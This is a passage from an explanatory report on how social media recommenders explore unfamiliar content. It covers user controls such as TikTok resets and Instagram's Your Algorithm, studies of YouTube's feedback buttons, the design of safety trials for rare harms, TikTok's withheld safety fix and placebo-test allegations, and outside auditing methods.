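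TikTok's Manage Topics has sliders for broad subjects such as travel, sports and food. According to The Independent's *TikTok finally gives users control over what they see*, the sliders can reduce a topic but not turn it off. Someone who turns down food to avoid dieting videos would probably see fewer recipes too. Keyword filters are more precise. Since 2025 these filters have also caught related words, so a filter on "remodeling" blocks "renovation" as well, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026), a reposted TechCrunch article. For eating disorders, this could block recovery videos along with harmful ones, because the two share so much vocabulary.

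Resetting the history turns an established account back into a new one, which makes it the most powerful exploration control many people have, although few would think of it that way. But it erases the record of the user's interest in comedy as well as in dieting, and dieting content can come back, as the previous section explained.

### Instagram's "Your Algorithm"

Instagram has gone further by letting people see and edit the topics behind their recommendations. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated), the tool launched in the US on 10 December 2025 for Reels, the app's short videos. It reached the Explore page on 15 April 2026 and the main feed on 10 June, and is now available worldwide in English.

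Instagram shows an AI-generated summary of the topics that influence a person's recommendations. The person can ask for more or less of each topic or type in new ones, and the change applies to Reels, Explore and the main feed at once. The app labels posts it recommends because of a listed interest, for example "From Running". Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that people used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but that as recommendations took over, "that tool quietly stopped working" (quoted in Social Media Today, 2026).

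Meta's other apps have similar tools. On Threads, people could at first make requests only in a public post beginning "Dear Algo". Since 16 June 2026, they have also been able to make requests privately and choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days. The Facebook version launched in October 2026 and covers the main feed and Reels (Sunil, 2026, *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*). Facebook users can also describe what they want to a chatbot.

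Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that when someone adds a new interest, Facebook gives that topic extra weight for a limited period. This amounts to user exploration at the user's request. If someone adds astronomy, for example, the system has little data on how they respond to it, and the boost provides some. Such exploration is easier to justify than the ordinary kind because the user chose the topic.

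Instagram's labels are less useful here. A label such as "From Running" marks a post that matches an interest already on the list. If the system is trying out a video that matches no listed interest, it would have no topic to put on the label, so the posts that most need an explanation may not get one. Instagram's announcement gives no figures on how many people use the tool or how much their feeds change.

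### Do the buttons work?

In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation, an internet advocacy non-profit, published a test of YouTube's feedback buttons with 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each recommended video. When a volunteer clicked it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons, chosen at random for each person. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* counts a later recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the person had rejected. Even the best button prevented fewer than half of these. One volunteer rejected a medical story about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. Over the next three months, YouTube kept recommending similar stories, including one about a man who drank six glowsticks.

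In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) used automated accounts instead of volunteers. In August 2022, 139 accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics. Each account then applied a single method for 40 rounds to test whether it would clear the topic from the homepage.

| Method | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) |
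|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| "Dislike" | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |

The large gap for "Not interested" probably arises because people and automated accounts use the button differently. The automated accounts pressed it up to 40 times and watched nothing in between. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube normally, and may have watched videos like the ones they had rejected. The button may therefore work for someone who is very persistent but do little for everyone else. The two studies also measured different things, and the second is small, with only five accounts and 50 homepage recommendations behind each combination of topic and method. None of the methods significantly reduced the topic in the list beside a video.

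"Don't recommend channel" doesn't block other channels on the same topic, and exploration makes this weakness worse. After the automated accounts used it, nearly all the remaining videos on the topic came from channels they had not blocked. A system that keeps looking for audiences for new creators will always have more channels to recommend, so a user who blocks one dieting channel may soon see another.

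The best recent evidence comes from the TikTok tests mentioned in the previous section. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to clone accounts by replaying one account's viewing record to TikTok under another account's name. Clones with identical histories can then behave differently, which isolates the effect of each action. The researchers cloned an account that had watched a lot of cooking and recorded the next 200 videos that each clone received:

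- If the clone kept watching cooking videos, they made up 30.5% of the feed.
- If it skipped them, they made up 16%.
- If it marked them "Not Interested", they made up 4.75%, which was not significantly different from a feed with no personalization.

The clones in the last group watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the rejection counted for more than the viewing time. This is encouraging for anyone who watches a dieting video and then regrets it. Rejecting the videos also took little effort, because when 4.75% of videos are about cooking, an account sees only nine or ten of them in 200.

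Kaplan and colleagues then made 15 longer runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" reduced the topic more than skipping did in ten runs, and skipping worked about as well in the other five. In the final phase, some accounts went back to watching the topic. For accounts that had only skipped it before, the topic surged back in all five cooking runs, four fitness runs and two betting runs. This was rarer for accounts that had used the button, but still happened for all three topics.

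A returning topic isn't necessarily a fault, because people change their minds about subjects like cooking. But with betting or dieting, renewed viewing may be the lapse the user was trying to prevent, and viewing time alone can't distinguish a lapse from a change of mind. The platform could ask whether the user still doesn't want the topic, and could keep it at its reduced level until they answer.

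These results don't show that people find the controls effective in daily life. The accounts acted on only one topic and behaved more consistently than most people do. (The next section covers allegations that some of TikTok's controls had no effect.) Many users also never find the button, which on TikTok is in the share menu or appears after a long press. Liu and colleagues estimate from a survey that 44% of adult YouTube users in the US did not know about "Not interested" and 65% did not know about "Don't recommend channel".

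### Showing users which items are experiments

Most platforms mix exploratory items in with the rest without marking them, and there is a practical case for doing so. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) varied the amount of hidden exploration in a study of over 600 people and found that some exploration had little effect on satisfaction. Perceived quality suffered when more than about 60% of the items were exploratory, which is far more than any platform would want.

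*An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* tested telling people about exploration instead of hiding it. Its 94 participants, paid workers recruited online, each chose a film to watch in two versions of a website. One version hid random films among the recommendations, making up 40% of the list. The other put them in a separate panel called "Random movies".

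| | Random films hidden | Random films in their own panel |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with random films | 0.97 | 1.71 |
| Interactions with recommended films | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| "This recommender system can be trusted" (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 3.17 |
| "Overall, I am satisfied with this system" (0 to 4) | 3.01 | 3.30 |

Being open about exploration therefore gave the system more data on unfamiliar films without reducing the data it collected on others. Participants also felt more in control. One wrote that they sometimes wanted a film outside their usual genre and could find one quickly in the random panel. Several complained that the list with hidden films seemed random, so they noticed the effects of exploration even when it was hidden.

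The result may be overstated, because the researchers dropped participants who were not keen to watch the film they had chosen, which removed some of the least satisfied people. The separate panel also combined two changes, labelling the random films and keeping them out of the way. An app that plays one full-screen video after another can add a label but has no room for a panel, and people might learn to swipe past the label as they do with advertisements. The platform would also have to interpret the responses differently. Someone who opens a panel of random films is in the mood for something new, so their reaction is a poor guide to how people would respond to the same film on an ordinary evening.

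Some services already keep part of their exploration in a separate place. Since 2015, Spotify has offered Discover Weekly, a playlist of songs new to the listener. In 2021, YouTube introduced a "New to you" tab for videos outside a viewer's usual recommendations. Both let people decide when to explore, which is probably the simplest form of consent. But they reach only the people who open them, and someone whose main feed has filled with dieting videos may not open them.

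### Letting users set how adventurous the feed is

A slider from "familiar" to "adventurous" is the most direct control over exploration. *Exploration on Demand* proposes giving users such control, but its evidence comes from 300 simulated users. Switching exploration on lowered the similarity between items in a list (from 0.34 to 0.26 in one setting), though conventional methods chose more relevant items. Because the users were simulated, these results don't show whether people would want to use the control.

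Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, tested a slider with real users. Over six weeks in late 2022, they randomly assigned 1,859 active MovieLens users to one of three homepages. The first was unchanged, the second had an extra row of broad recommendations, and the third had the same kind of row plus a slider with five levels. The researchers had sorted all films into 24 clusters by their characteristics, and the slider set how many clusters the recommendations were drawn from, ranging from 5 at level 1 to all 24 at level 5. Strictly speaking, the slider controlled diversity and not exploration, because the films were still ones the system predicted the user would like.

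Users rarely moved the slider. Over the six weeks, those with broad tastes moved it 0.93 times on average and those with narrow tastes 0.67 times. Their favourite level averaged 3.2, close to the default of 3. The slider also went back to 3 at every login, so anyone who preferred another level had to set it again each time, which probably discouraged use.

Even so, users with narrow tastes seemed to benefit from having the slider. They logged in 8.3 times a month, against 5.7 for similar users of the unchanged site. Among users with broad tastes, those with the slider saved fewer films to watch later (0.69 per visit, compared with 1.03). The researchers tested many such differences, so a few would look real by chance.

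Sun and colleagues conclude that people were happier with the ready-made row than with the slider, but the evidence is thin. About 220 people answered the survey, and on a five-point scale the ready-made row scored only 0.05 points higher among users with broad tastes and 0.11 points higher among those with narrow tastes. Both versions scored slightly higher than the unchanged site. A platform could reasonably offer a slider that remembers its setting, but it should expect most people to leave it alone and choose the starting level accordingly.

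The slider should change the amount of exploration without changing the safety checks. In a session of 50 videos, an exploration share of 2% means one exploratory video, and a share of 20% means ten. If a teenager moves the slider to its 20% maximum, all ten exploratory videos should still have been reviewed.

### Putting stated wishes into the reward

A control works only if it changes what the system tries to maximize. Suppose the user from the earlier examples types "more astronomy, less dieting". A language model can score how well each video matches the request. Astronomy gets 1 and dieting gets 0. Comedy gets 0.5, because the request didn't mention it. The platform can then combine this with the predicted watch fraction:

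reward = (1 − w) × predicted engagement + w × match with stated wishes

The weight w sets how much the request counts. The table shows the reward for each topic, with the highest in bold.

| Topic | Predicted engagement | Match | w = 0.05 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.64 | **0.62** | 0.58 |
| Astronomy | 0.40 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.52 | **0.70** |
| Dieting | 0.70 | 0 | **0.67** | 0.56 | 0.35 |

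If w is below about 0.09, the request changes the scores but dieting still ranks first. Between 0.09 and 0.33, comedy ranks first, so the user avoids dieting but doesn't get astronomy. Astronomy ranks first, as the user asked, only when w is above 0.33. A company that set w to 0.05 could truthfully say that its algorithm takes users' wishes into account, so a promise of control means little unless the company also publishes the weight or, better, a measurement of how much feeds change.

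The effect of each weight also depends on how widely its score varies. Predicted engagement ranges only from 0.40 to 0.70 here, while the match with the request ranges from 0 to 1. At w = 0.5, where the weights are equal, the match can move a video's score by up to 0.50 and engagement can move it by only 0.15. A platform that publishes its weights should therefore also publish the typical spread of each score.

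Time limits matter just as much. If w starts at 0.5 and halves every week, astronomy leads in the first week, comedy in the second and third, and dieting again from the fourth week on, although the user never withdrew the request. Short limits make sense for some requests, such as the one for less stressful news that Threads lets people make for a few days. They make much less sense for "no dieting videos", so users should be able to make a request permanent. When the boost for an added topic ends, the platform could ask the user whether to keep it, because relying on watch fraction instead would drop astronomy.

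If a user makes no request, every topic gets a match of 0.5, and the ranking is the same as ranking by engagement, whatever the weight. Without a request, this user's feed would favour dieting even at w = 0.9.

No single value of w is correct for everyone. In the example, moving from dieting to astronomy lowers viewing by 43%, so a company will be tempted to set w just high enough for people to notice a change. It would be fairer to raise w step by step for randomly chosen users who have made requests, ask them whether their feeds now reflect what they want, and stop when the answers no longer improve.

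### Choosing another ranking, or another provider

A chronological feed is the most familiar alternative ranking, and some laws require platforms to offer a ranking that doesn't rely on profiling (the section on regulators covers these duties). A chronological feed protects people from unwanted experiments by ending all of them. Someone who follows only comedy accounts will see only comedy until they look for something else. People who want fewer rabbit holes but still want to discover things need a ranking other than chronological order.

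Outside providers could give users more control over exploration. Bluesky has let outside developers publish custom feeds since 2023, and users can add them alongside the company's own. An astronomy club could run a feed of good beginners' posts, and a charity could run one for people recovering from eating disorders, with reviewers who can tell recovery stories from harmful ones. This would give the people affected by a recommender some authority over it, without requiring everyone to agree on a single design.

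On platforms that don't allow this, outsiders have to change the feed without the company's cooperation. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a browser extension to re-rank Facebook, Reddit and X, which worked only for volunteers on desktop computers. An extension that only re-orders a feed can also show only the posts the platform sends. X's system picks a limited set of candidate posts before ranking them, and if none of those is about astronomy, re-ordering can't add any. Exploring beyond those candidates requires access to the catalogue, as Bluesky's feed builders have, or at least the ability to insert posts.

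Outside providers also start with no record of what similar users enjoyed, so their early recommendations may be poor. Sharing that record would help them but would expose private viewing histories to more companies. A provider that ranks by clicks because it can observe nothing else will make the same mistake as a platform that ranks by clicks. To choose between providers, users need to know what each one maximizes and who checks its unfamiliar items for harm.

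### Who uses the controls, and what they ask for

The most common objection to these controls is that few people will use them. Social Media Today says of Your Algorithm that "people won't use it", and suspects that Meta is counting on that. The article has no usage data, but its prediction is consistent with the 2024 workshop described earlier, where most platforms said that only a few percent of users touched such controls.

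Few people use these controls, partly because of how they are designed. People can't press a button they've never heard of, and they have little reason to keep adjusting a slider that resets itself. *Instagram is testing a more convenient way to tune recommendations* (Mangalam, 2026) describes a test of shortcuts that let people open Your Algorithm while browsing, which should help. The few who do use controls may also need them most, such as a person in recovery who never wants to see another dieting video. Their requests can also help other users. If many people who watched the same videos as another user asked for less dieting content, the platform can predict that this user would want less of it too, much as Facebook learned to predict dislikes from a small number of reactions.

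But even good controls matter less than the default. Suppose every user is like the one in the example, with a feed full of dieting videos worth −0.8 each. If 5% of them ask for astronomy, worth +0.6, and get it, average welfare rises by 0.07 per video. If the platform instead changes the default reward so that everyone gets comedy, worth +0.2, average welfare rises by 1.0, about 14 times as much, without users having to do anything. Offering controls is therefore not an adequate answer to criticism of a platform's default feed.

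Some people will use the controls to narrow their feeds, which is another objection to offering them, but in most cases that is the user's business. When Sun and colleagues interviewed 17 MovieLens users, 12 of the 16 who discussed pigeonholing said they had felt pigeonholed by recommendations. Of the ten who gave an opinion on being pigeonholed, six were neutral because they found narrow and broad lists useful at different times. If an astronomer asks for only astronomy, a platform would need a better reason to override the request than a general belief in variety.

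Harmful requests are harder to handle. If a user types "more extreme dieting", dieting scores highest on both match and engagement, so it ranks first at every value of w, and giving more weight to users' wishes makes the feed worse. As suggested earlier, a request for a sensitive topic should raise its cap without removing it. A platform could also apply a request for less of a sensitive topic immediately but wait a day before acting on a request for more, as some gambling sites do when customers ask to raise their deposit limits. A user who still wants the change the next day is more likely to have thought about it.

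Users also can't ask to be surprised through a topic list. They can add astronomy only if they have thought of it, and the best discoveries are often subjects they hadn't thought of. A user can type "surprise me" into a text box, but that gives the system no topic to match. If the system treats every unfamiliar video as a match, it will earn a reward for showing videos the user ignores, which is the problem with the flat bonus described in the section on algorithms.

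It would be better to treat "surprise me" as a request for a larger exploration share, and to count a surprise as a success only if the user says it was worth seeing. The user could add exclusions, as in "surprise me, but never with dieting". At a share of 10%, five of the next 50 videos would come from a screened pool of unfamiliar topics, excluding dieting. The user could discover a topic such as astronomy without having to ask for it.

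## Testing an exploration policy inside the platform

Whether a platform sets the exploration share itself or leaves it to a slider, it has to try the policy on real people to learn what it does. The usual test compares average engagement over two weeks. That is long enough to learn whether exploration bores people, but a poor way to learn whether it harms a few of them. A trial that could detect harm would go roughly like this:

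1. Before the trial, write down the welfare measure, the harms to look for and the largest increase in each that the company would accept.
2. Assign users at random to the new policy or the old one, and keep them there.
3. Log the probability of every exploratory choice.
4. Compare the most exposed users in each group as well as the averages.
5. Continue long enough for a topic to take over a feed, and follow both groups afterwards.
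6. Stop early if harm passes a limit fixed in advance.

### Setting the limits first

Suppose a company checks 20 unrelated measures after a trial and counts a difference as real if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. Even if exploration does nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one measure will seem to change. An analyst who wants to launch the policy can call the bad changes flukes and report the good ones. Naming one or two main measures before the trial prevents this.

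The platform could measure welfare by surveying users about exploratory items. For harm, it has to use something it can count, such as the number of users whose feeds consist mostly of extreme dieting or self-harm material for a week. This count is only a proxy for illness, which platforms can't observe.

The limit has to be a number because "no significant difference" may only mean that the trial was too small. Suppose one user in 10,000 comes to harm without exploration, and a trial with 100,000 users per group finds ten cases in each. The policy could still have nearly doubled the rate of harm. A better rule is to launch only if the trial rules out an increase larger than the limit, say 0.2 per 10,000 users. The company then has to show that the policy is safe enough, and can't pass by running a trial that is too small.

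### How many people it takes to find a rare harm

A common approximation for the size of a trial is:

n = 16p / d²

Here n is the number of users in each group, p is the rate of harm without the policy, and d is the smallest rise the company wants to detect. The 16 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting that rise, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. To detect a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per 10,000 users:

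n = 16 × 0.0001 / 0.00002² = 4,000,000

With 4 million users per group, the company should expect about 400 cases under the old policy and 480 under the new one. Chance typically moves the gap between the groups by about 30, so a gap of 80 is larger than chance would usually produce. With 400,000 users per group, the expected gap would be 8, and chance would typically move it by about 9.

| Users harmed without the policy | Users per group to detect a 20% rise | Users per group to detect a 10% rise |
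|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 million | 16 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40 million | 160 million |

If the policy raises the rate to 1.2, about 80 more people will come to harm during the trial that detects the increase. The same arithmetic applies when a company tests a new protection, but the 80 are then in the group that goes without it. Tests for rare harms have to be large, so it matters a great deal who is in that group.

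The groups don't have to be equal, though. On a platform with 150 million users, a comparison group of about 2 million is enough to detect the same difference if everyone else gets the safer version. This halves the number of extra people harmed.

### Looking at the most exposed users

Averages can hide the users an exploration policy harms most. In a hypothetical trial, dieting content makes up 1% of the average feed. Exploration doubles the share of users whose feeds are about half dieting content, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The average rises only to about 1.05%, which few engineers would notice, but another 1,000 users per million now have such feeds.

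A test needs only about 24,000 users per group to detect that doubling, because the pattern is more common than the harm and increases more. A platform can therefore find a dangerous pattern of exposure before enough people are hurt to measure the harm itself. It still needs other evidence that the pattern is dangerous, which might come from clinicians or earlier studies.

The comparison has to keep the benefit of random assignment. Analysts can compare the most exposed 0.1% of each group, or people they classed as vulnerable before the trial began. They can't compare only the people who saw a dieting video during the trial, because the policy influenced who saw one.

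Logged probabilities can help analysts identify which exploratory items caused a problem. Suppose the system had a 5% chance of showing a fitness video to each of 100,000 users. About 5,000 users, chosen at random, saw it. If they later watch extreme dieting videos more often than the other 95,000, the fitness video is probably the reason. When the probabilities differ between users, analysts can correct for this by weighting each showing by 1/probability.

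Harm from the policy, like its benefits, can spread from the test group to the control group, which makes the policy look safer than it is. Splitting the content as well as the users between the groups prevents this.

### How long to run the trial, and when to stop it

Three months seems a sensible minimum for the trial, with a smaller group followed for a year, because a topic can take many sessions to fill a feed and some platform results reversed only after months. The recommender keeps what it learned from the exploratory views after the trial ends, so the platform should be ready to remove those views from users' histories if the policy proves harmful.

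A trial this long needs a stopping rule, but each extra check of the results raises the chance of a false alarm. If analysts check ten times and use the usual 5% standard each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Medical researchers often require much stronger evidence to stop a trial early, such as a difference of three standard deviations. They also commonly have an independent committee review the interim results, so that people with a stake in the outcome don't decide whether to continue.

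A platform could use a looser standard for harm and pause the trial when the difference reaches two standard deviations. With ten interim checks, this would pause a harmless policy about one time in ten, which is acceptable. A quarter of the way through the trial above, a policy that doubled the harm would show about 200 cases against 100, a difference of nearly six standard deviations. A 20% rise would show 120 against 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rule therefore detects severe harm early, but may detect a subtle rise only at the end.

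The trial also needs a limit for individuals, to protect anyone whose feed has already become harmful. For example, if more than half of someone's recommendations in a day concern self-harm, the platform could immediately restore every protection, whichever group the person is in, and count the event as a case of harm. Doctors do something similar when they give effective treatment to a trial patient who is getting worse. With this limit, the trial can't measure the effects of weeks of such a feed, but no platform should run an experiment to find those out.

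### TikTok's control group

TikTok's test of a safeguard against "filter bubbles" had a different aim from the trial described above. In 2021 the company changed its algorithm to stop flooding users with harmful content, but kept 10% of US users, about 15 million people, on the old version. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg Businessweek's August report on the test, which lasted up to a year. TikTok did not tell the public about it, according to Tubefilter (2026). The safeguard limited repetition, but a trial of limits on exploration would also leave one group with weaker protection.

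Bloomberg's source was a confidential 14-page review that TikTok wrote in March 2023, after Businessweek asked about teen safety. Android Authority attributes the review to TikTok's algorithm and safety teams. It was under a court seal when Bloomberg first reported on it. According to Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek news report, Businessweek made it public in September.

The review examined the account of a 16-year-old boy from New York who died by suicide in February 2022. TikTok had randomly selected his account for the experiment on 25 January (Fortune, 2026). In his last two weeks he saw 7,563 videos, about 540 a day. The reviewers found that 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break TikTok's rules. Almost 10% did break them, specifically the rules on normalizing suicide or self-harm (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety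 features for some users*). The reviewers wrote that the company's protections "did not take effect on this user by design".

TikTok's own findings describe what was in the feed. They do not establish why he died, and a review of one account can't show how much the safeguard would have changed. But about 5,500 of the videos were within the rules, so checking each video individually would not have blocked them.

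The reviewers also explained why some users went without the safeguard, describing "a delicate balance" between keeping people safe and being able to measure how the change affected the company's main figures, such as the number of people using the app each day. They recommended shrinking the control group to below 1%, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out of its 2021 filter bubble* (2026).

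Some rough arithmetic suggests what the larger group gained the company. Assume that TikTok had 150 million US users, that half of them opened the app on a given day, and that analysts used a single day's data on app use:

| Control group | People without the safeguard | Smallest detectable change in daily use | Smallest detectable change in a harm affecting 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 million | 0.04 percentage points | 8% |
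| 1% | 1.5 million | 0.11 percentage points | 23% |

Leaving another 13.5 million people without the safeguard made the measurement of app use very little better. The last column shows a better reason for a large group, which is that it can detect an 8% change in harm rather than only a 23% change. But that matters only if the company uses the group to measure harm, and the reported purpose was to learn whether the safer feed was less "sticky".

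A TikTok spokesperson told Businessweek that the company was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users", especially teenagers. On 19 August two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, sent the company 13 questions and asked for answers by 1 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok's safety experiment*, reports that the senators asked who had known about the test, when executives learned of it and why it included minors. They also asked for a list of every US experiment in which TikTok had "withheld, disabled, delayed, or reduced a safety feature", with the number of users and minors in each.

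The senators called the decision "depraved", but they grant in their letter, published by the U.S. Senate, that "testing for effectiveness is common practice". Their complaint is that TikTok seemed fixated on engagement and that the control group included minors. The list they asked for would be useful whatever one thinks of this case, because outsiders otherwise learn of such tests only through leaks and lawsuits.

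### New York's allegations of placebo tests

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 and filed an expanded complaint under seal at the end of August 2026. The new claims became public on 7 October. They are allegations, and TikTok has broadly denied New York's case in court.

James alleges that TikTok gave the control group in its safety tests an experience it had made "less safe by design", as Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports. TikTok confirmed in a court filing that its tests may leave some users with "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

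The two sides seem to be using different baselines. The control group had less protection than the other 90%, but no less than it had the day before the launch, which is TikTok's baseline. That baseline works only for people who never had the safeguard. Novak Jones (2026), in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*, describes the complaint as alleging that TikTok turned safety features off for randomly selected users. If that is right, TikTok's position is weaker, because taking a protection away is harder to defend than being slow to provide it.

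The other allegations concern Algo Refresh, the tool for resetting recommendations. According to the complaint, TikTok ran "ghost" or placebo tests in 2023 on thousands of users who had chosen to reset their feeds, including teenagers and children. These users believed the reset had worked, but their feeds did not change. TikTok allegedly compared them with people who got the real tool, to measure the effects on time spent in the app and on advertising revenue. The complaint quotes a product manager for digital wellbeing who had warned colleagues that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that".

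A group given a fake reset is scientifically useful because comparing real and fake resets separates the tool's effect from other causes of improvement. People probably press reset when their feeds are at their worst, so many feeds would improve afterwards anyway. Pressing the button might also make people choose videos more carefully. But patients in a placebo trial normally know they may get the placebo and have agreed to take that chance. According to New York, TikTok's users had asked for help with their feeds and wrongly believed they had received it.

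A platform could get much the same information as a placebo test, without deceiving users, by randomly varying who sees a prompt about the tool. Suppose 6% of people who see the prompt use the reset, compared with 2% of everyone else, and everyone who presses the button gets a working reset. The prompt changes the behavior of only four users in 100, so its average effect is 1/25 of the effect on a person who resets. The trial then needs 25², or 625, times as many people. If a placebo test needed 2,000 users per group, this one would need 1.25 million. A platform with 150 million users could run it, and the worst that happens to anyone is an unwanted prompt. The method assumes that the prompt changes people's viewing only by getting them to use the reset.

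TikTok says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to see how they work in the real world. New York's case against TikTok was still pending in October. TikTok settled a similar case with Alabama in September for up to $300 million and agreed to change how the app works for teenagers there, but a settlement is not a court's finding.

### When a platform may withhold a protection

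An untested safety feature may not work. TikTok had promoted videos that urge people to take a break from scrolling, but OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) quotes an executive who called them "useful in a good talking point" and "not altogether effective". Without a comparison group, a company can take credit for a feature that does nothing. Nobody has the feature before launch, so if the company can't give it to everyone at once, choosing the first users at random leaves nobody worse off than any other order would.

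This justification weakens as evidence comes in. Medical ethicists usually require equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, normally requires doctors to compare a new treatment with the best proven one. It allows exceptions only if going without the proven treatment would not add to patients' risk of serious or irreversible harm. Doctors must also reconsider a trial once its results are conclusive.

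TikTok gave the safeguard to 90% of users, which suggests that it expected the change to help. But companies often launch features on thin evidence, and the European Commission doubts that TikTok's current dispersion works, so a control group could have been defensible at first. A test of stickiness, though, can't resolve uncertainty about safety. If TikTok had good evidence of a benefit while the test was still running, the medical standard would have required it to stop withholding the safeguard.

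A company could fairly argue that it needs to measure how a safety feature affects engagement, since a feature that drives people to a less careful rival may protect nobody. But the test doesn't need to run for a year or include 15 million people or anyone under 18. TikTok's own reviewers apparently thought a tenth of the group would be enough.

Tests on minors are the hardest to defend. Medical researchers generally need a parent's permission and, where the child is old enough, the child's agreement. In the US, the main rules on research with human subjects cover federally funded studies and trials of drugs and medical devices, so they usually don't apply to a company testing its own app. Accepting the terms of service is a poor substitute for consent, because hardly anyone reads the terms and they don't describe the particular test.

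Leaving minors out of all tests would be a mistake too, because results from adults may not apply to them. A platform could instead roll out the safeguard to everyone over a few weeks, in random order. If a quarter of users get it immediately and another quarter in each of the next three weeks, the average wait is a week and a half. On a platform of 150 million, that adds up to 225 million user-weeks without protection, compared with 780 million if the safeguard is withheld from 15 million people for a year. No one waits longer than three weeks, but the rollout can't detect effects that take months to appear.

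For longer tests, the platform could ask adults to volunteer. Recruiting four million volunteers is unrealistic, but Mozilla recruited more than 22,000 for its YouTube study, so a large platform could probably find the 48,000 needed for the exposure test described above. Volunteers aren't typical users, and they should not include the most vulnerable users, whom the company would still have to monitor after launch.

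### Experiments that no one designs one by one

A bandit algorithm is harder to review than an ordinary A/B test. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) acknowledge that large-scale experiments on users are not new. But they argue that autonomous experimentation, in which the system itself runs the experiments, poses distinct risks that had received too little attention and resists some common remedies.

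Ethical review is harder for a bandit than for an A/B test. A review board can read the plan for an A/B test, which specifies the two versions and how many people will get each. A bandit makes millions of choices a day and changes its behaviour with every batch of data, so nobody can approve each choice, and users can't give specific consent to experiments the system hasn't yet selected. The burden of exploration may also shift to one group of users without anyone deciding that it should, as it did to teenagers in the LinUCB example.

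A board could instead approve the bandit algorithm's limits: the pool of items, the maximum exploration share, the users who get a safer pool, and the stopping rule. Engineers would need new approval to change any of these. The algorithm also shouldn't control which trial group each user joins. If it could move users to whichever version held their attention, it would send more of them to a harmful version whenever that version was more engaging.

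Exploration also has no natural end date, so the monitoring must continue indefinitely. A platform can keep a permanent comparison group for exploration without withholding any protection, by giving a random 1% of users a feed with every safeguard but no deliberate exploration. It can replace the users in this group every few months so that nobody misses out for long. They will discover fewer new interests in the meantime, but that loss is much easier to justify than leaving people without a safeguard.

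## Auditing a feed from outside

A company that runs its own trial knows which recommendations were exploratory because its system chose them. Outsiders see only the videos that appear, not the system's predictions or how uncertain those predictions were. They have to infer exploration from the user's history, and can mistake ordinary recommendations for exploratory ones or vice versa.

An outside auditor can tell that a topic is new to the user, but this doesn't establish that the recommender is exploring. As the first section explained, a recommender can show a new topic to exploit what it already knows, and it can also explore within a familiar topic. Outside auditors can therefore measure what a feed contains much better than they can explain why an item is there.

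### What each method can establish

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform shows them. They control everything an account does, so they can change one behaviour and attribute the difference in the feed to it. They know the account's full history, so they can tell whether a topic is new to the account, but not whether the system was unsure about the topic. Giving two accounts identical histories helps a little, because any remaining difference between their feeds may be partly due to chance, as in epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. But a UCB system could show both accounts the same exploratory video, and feeds can also differ because the platform has put the accounts in different A/B tests.

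Real users can donate their data to researchers, because European data protection law (the GDPR) entitles them to a copy of what a company holds on them. On TikTok, the copy includes a history of the videos the app played. This data records real behaviour over long periods, but researchers can't vary anything, so they can't easily tell whether someone watches astronomy because the feed offers it or the other way round. They can also only infer which videos were exploratory, by checking whether each one resembles earlier videos.

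Browser tools that re-rank a feed can measure effects on people, which artificial accounts can't. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and hostility to the other party, and the tool showed people more or fewer of them. Participants' feelings towards the other party shifted by two points on a 100-point scale. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people shown fewer of these posts also spent less time on X and gave fewer likes.

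The researchers did not need X's cooperation, whereas earlier experiments with Meta could test only changes the company had approved. But a re-ranking tool receives posts without the reasons X chose them, so it can't distinguish exploration from exploitation in the original feed. Researchers could use the tool to add exploration, by inserting posts on unfamiliar topics for a random half of volunteers and asking whether they were glad to see them.

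Only platform data obtained under law could settle the matter directly. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. The most useful records would be the predicted response to each item, the uncertainty of that prediction and the probability of showing the item, but researchers can't obtain these if the company never logged them.

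### How much of TikTok's feed is exploration

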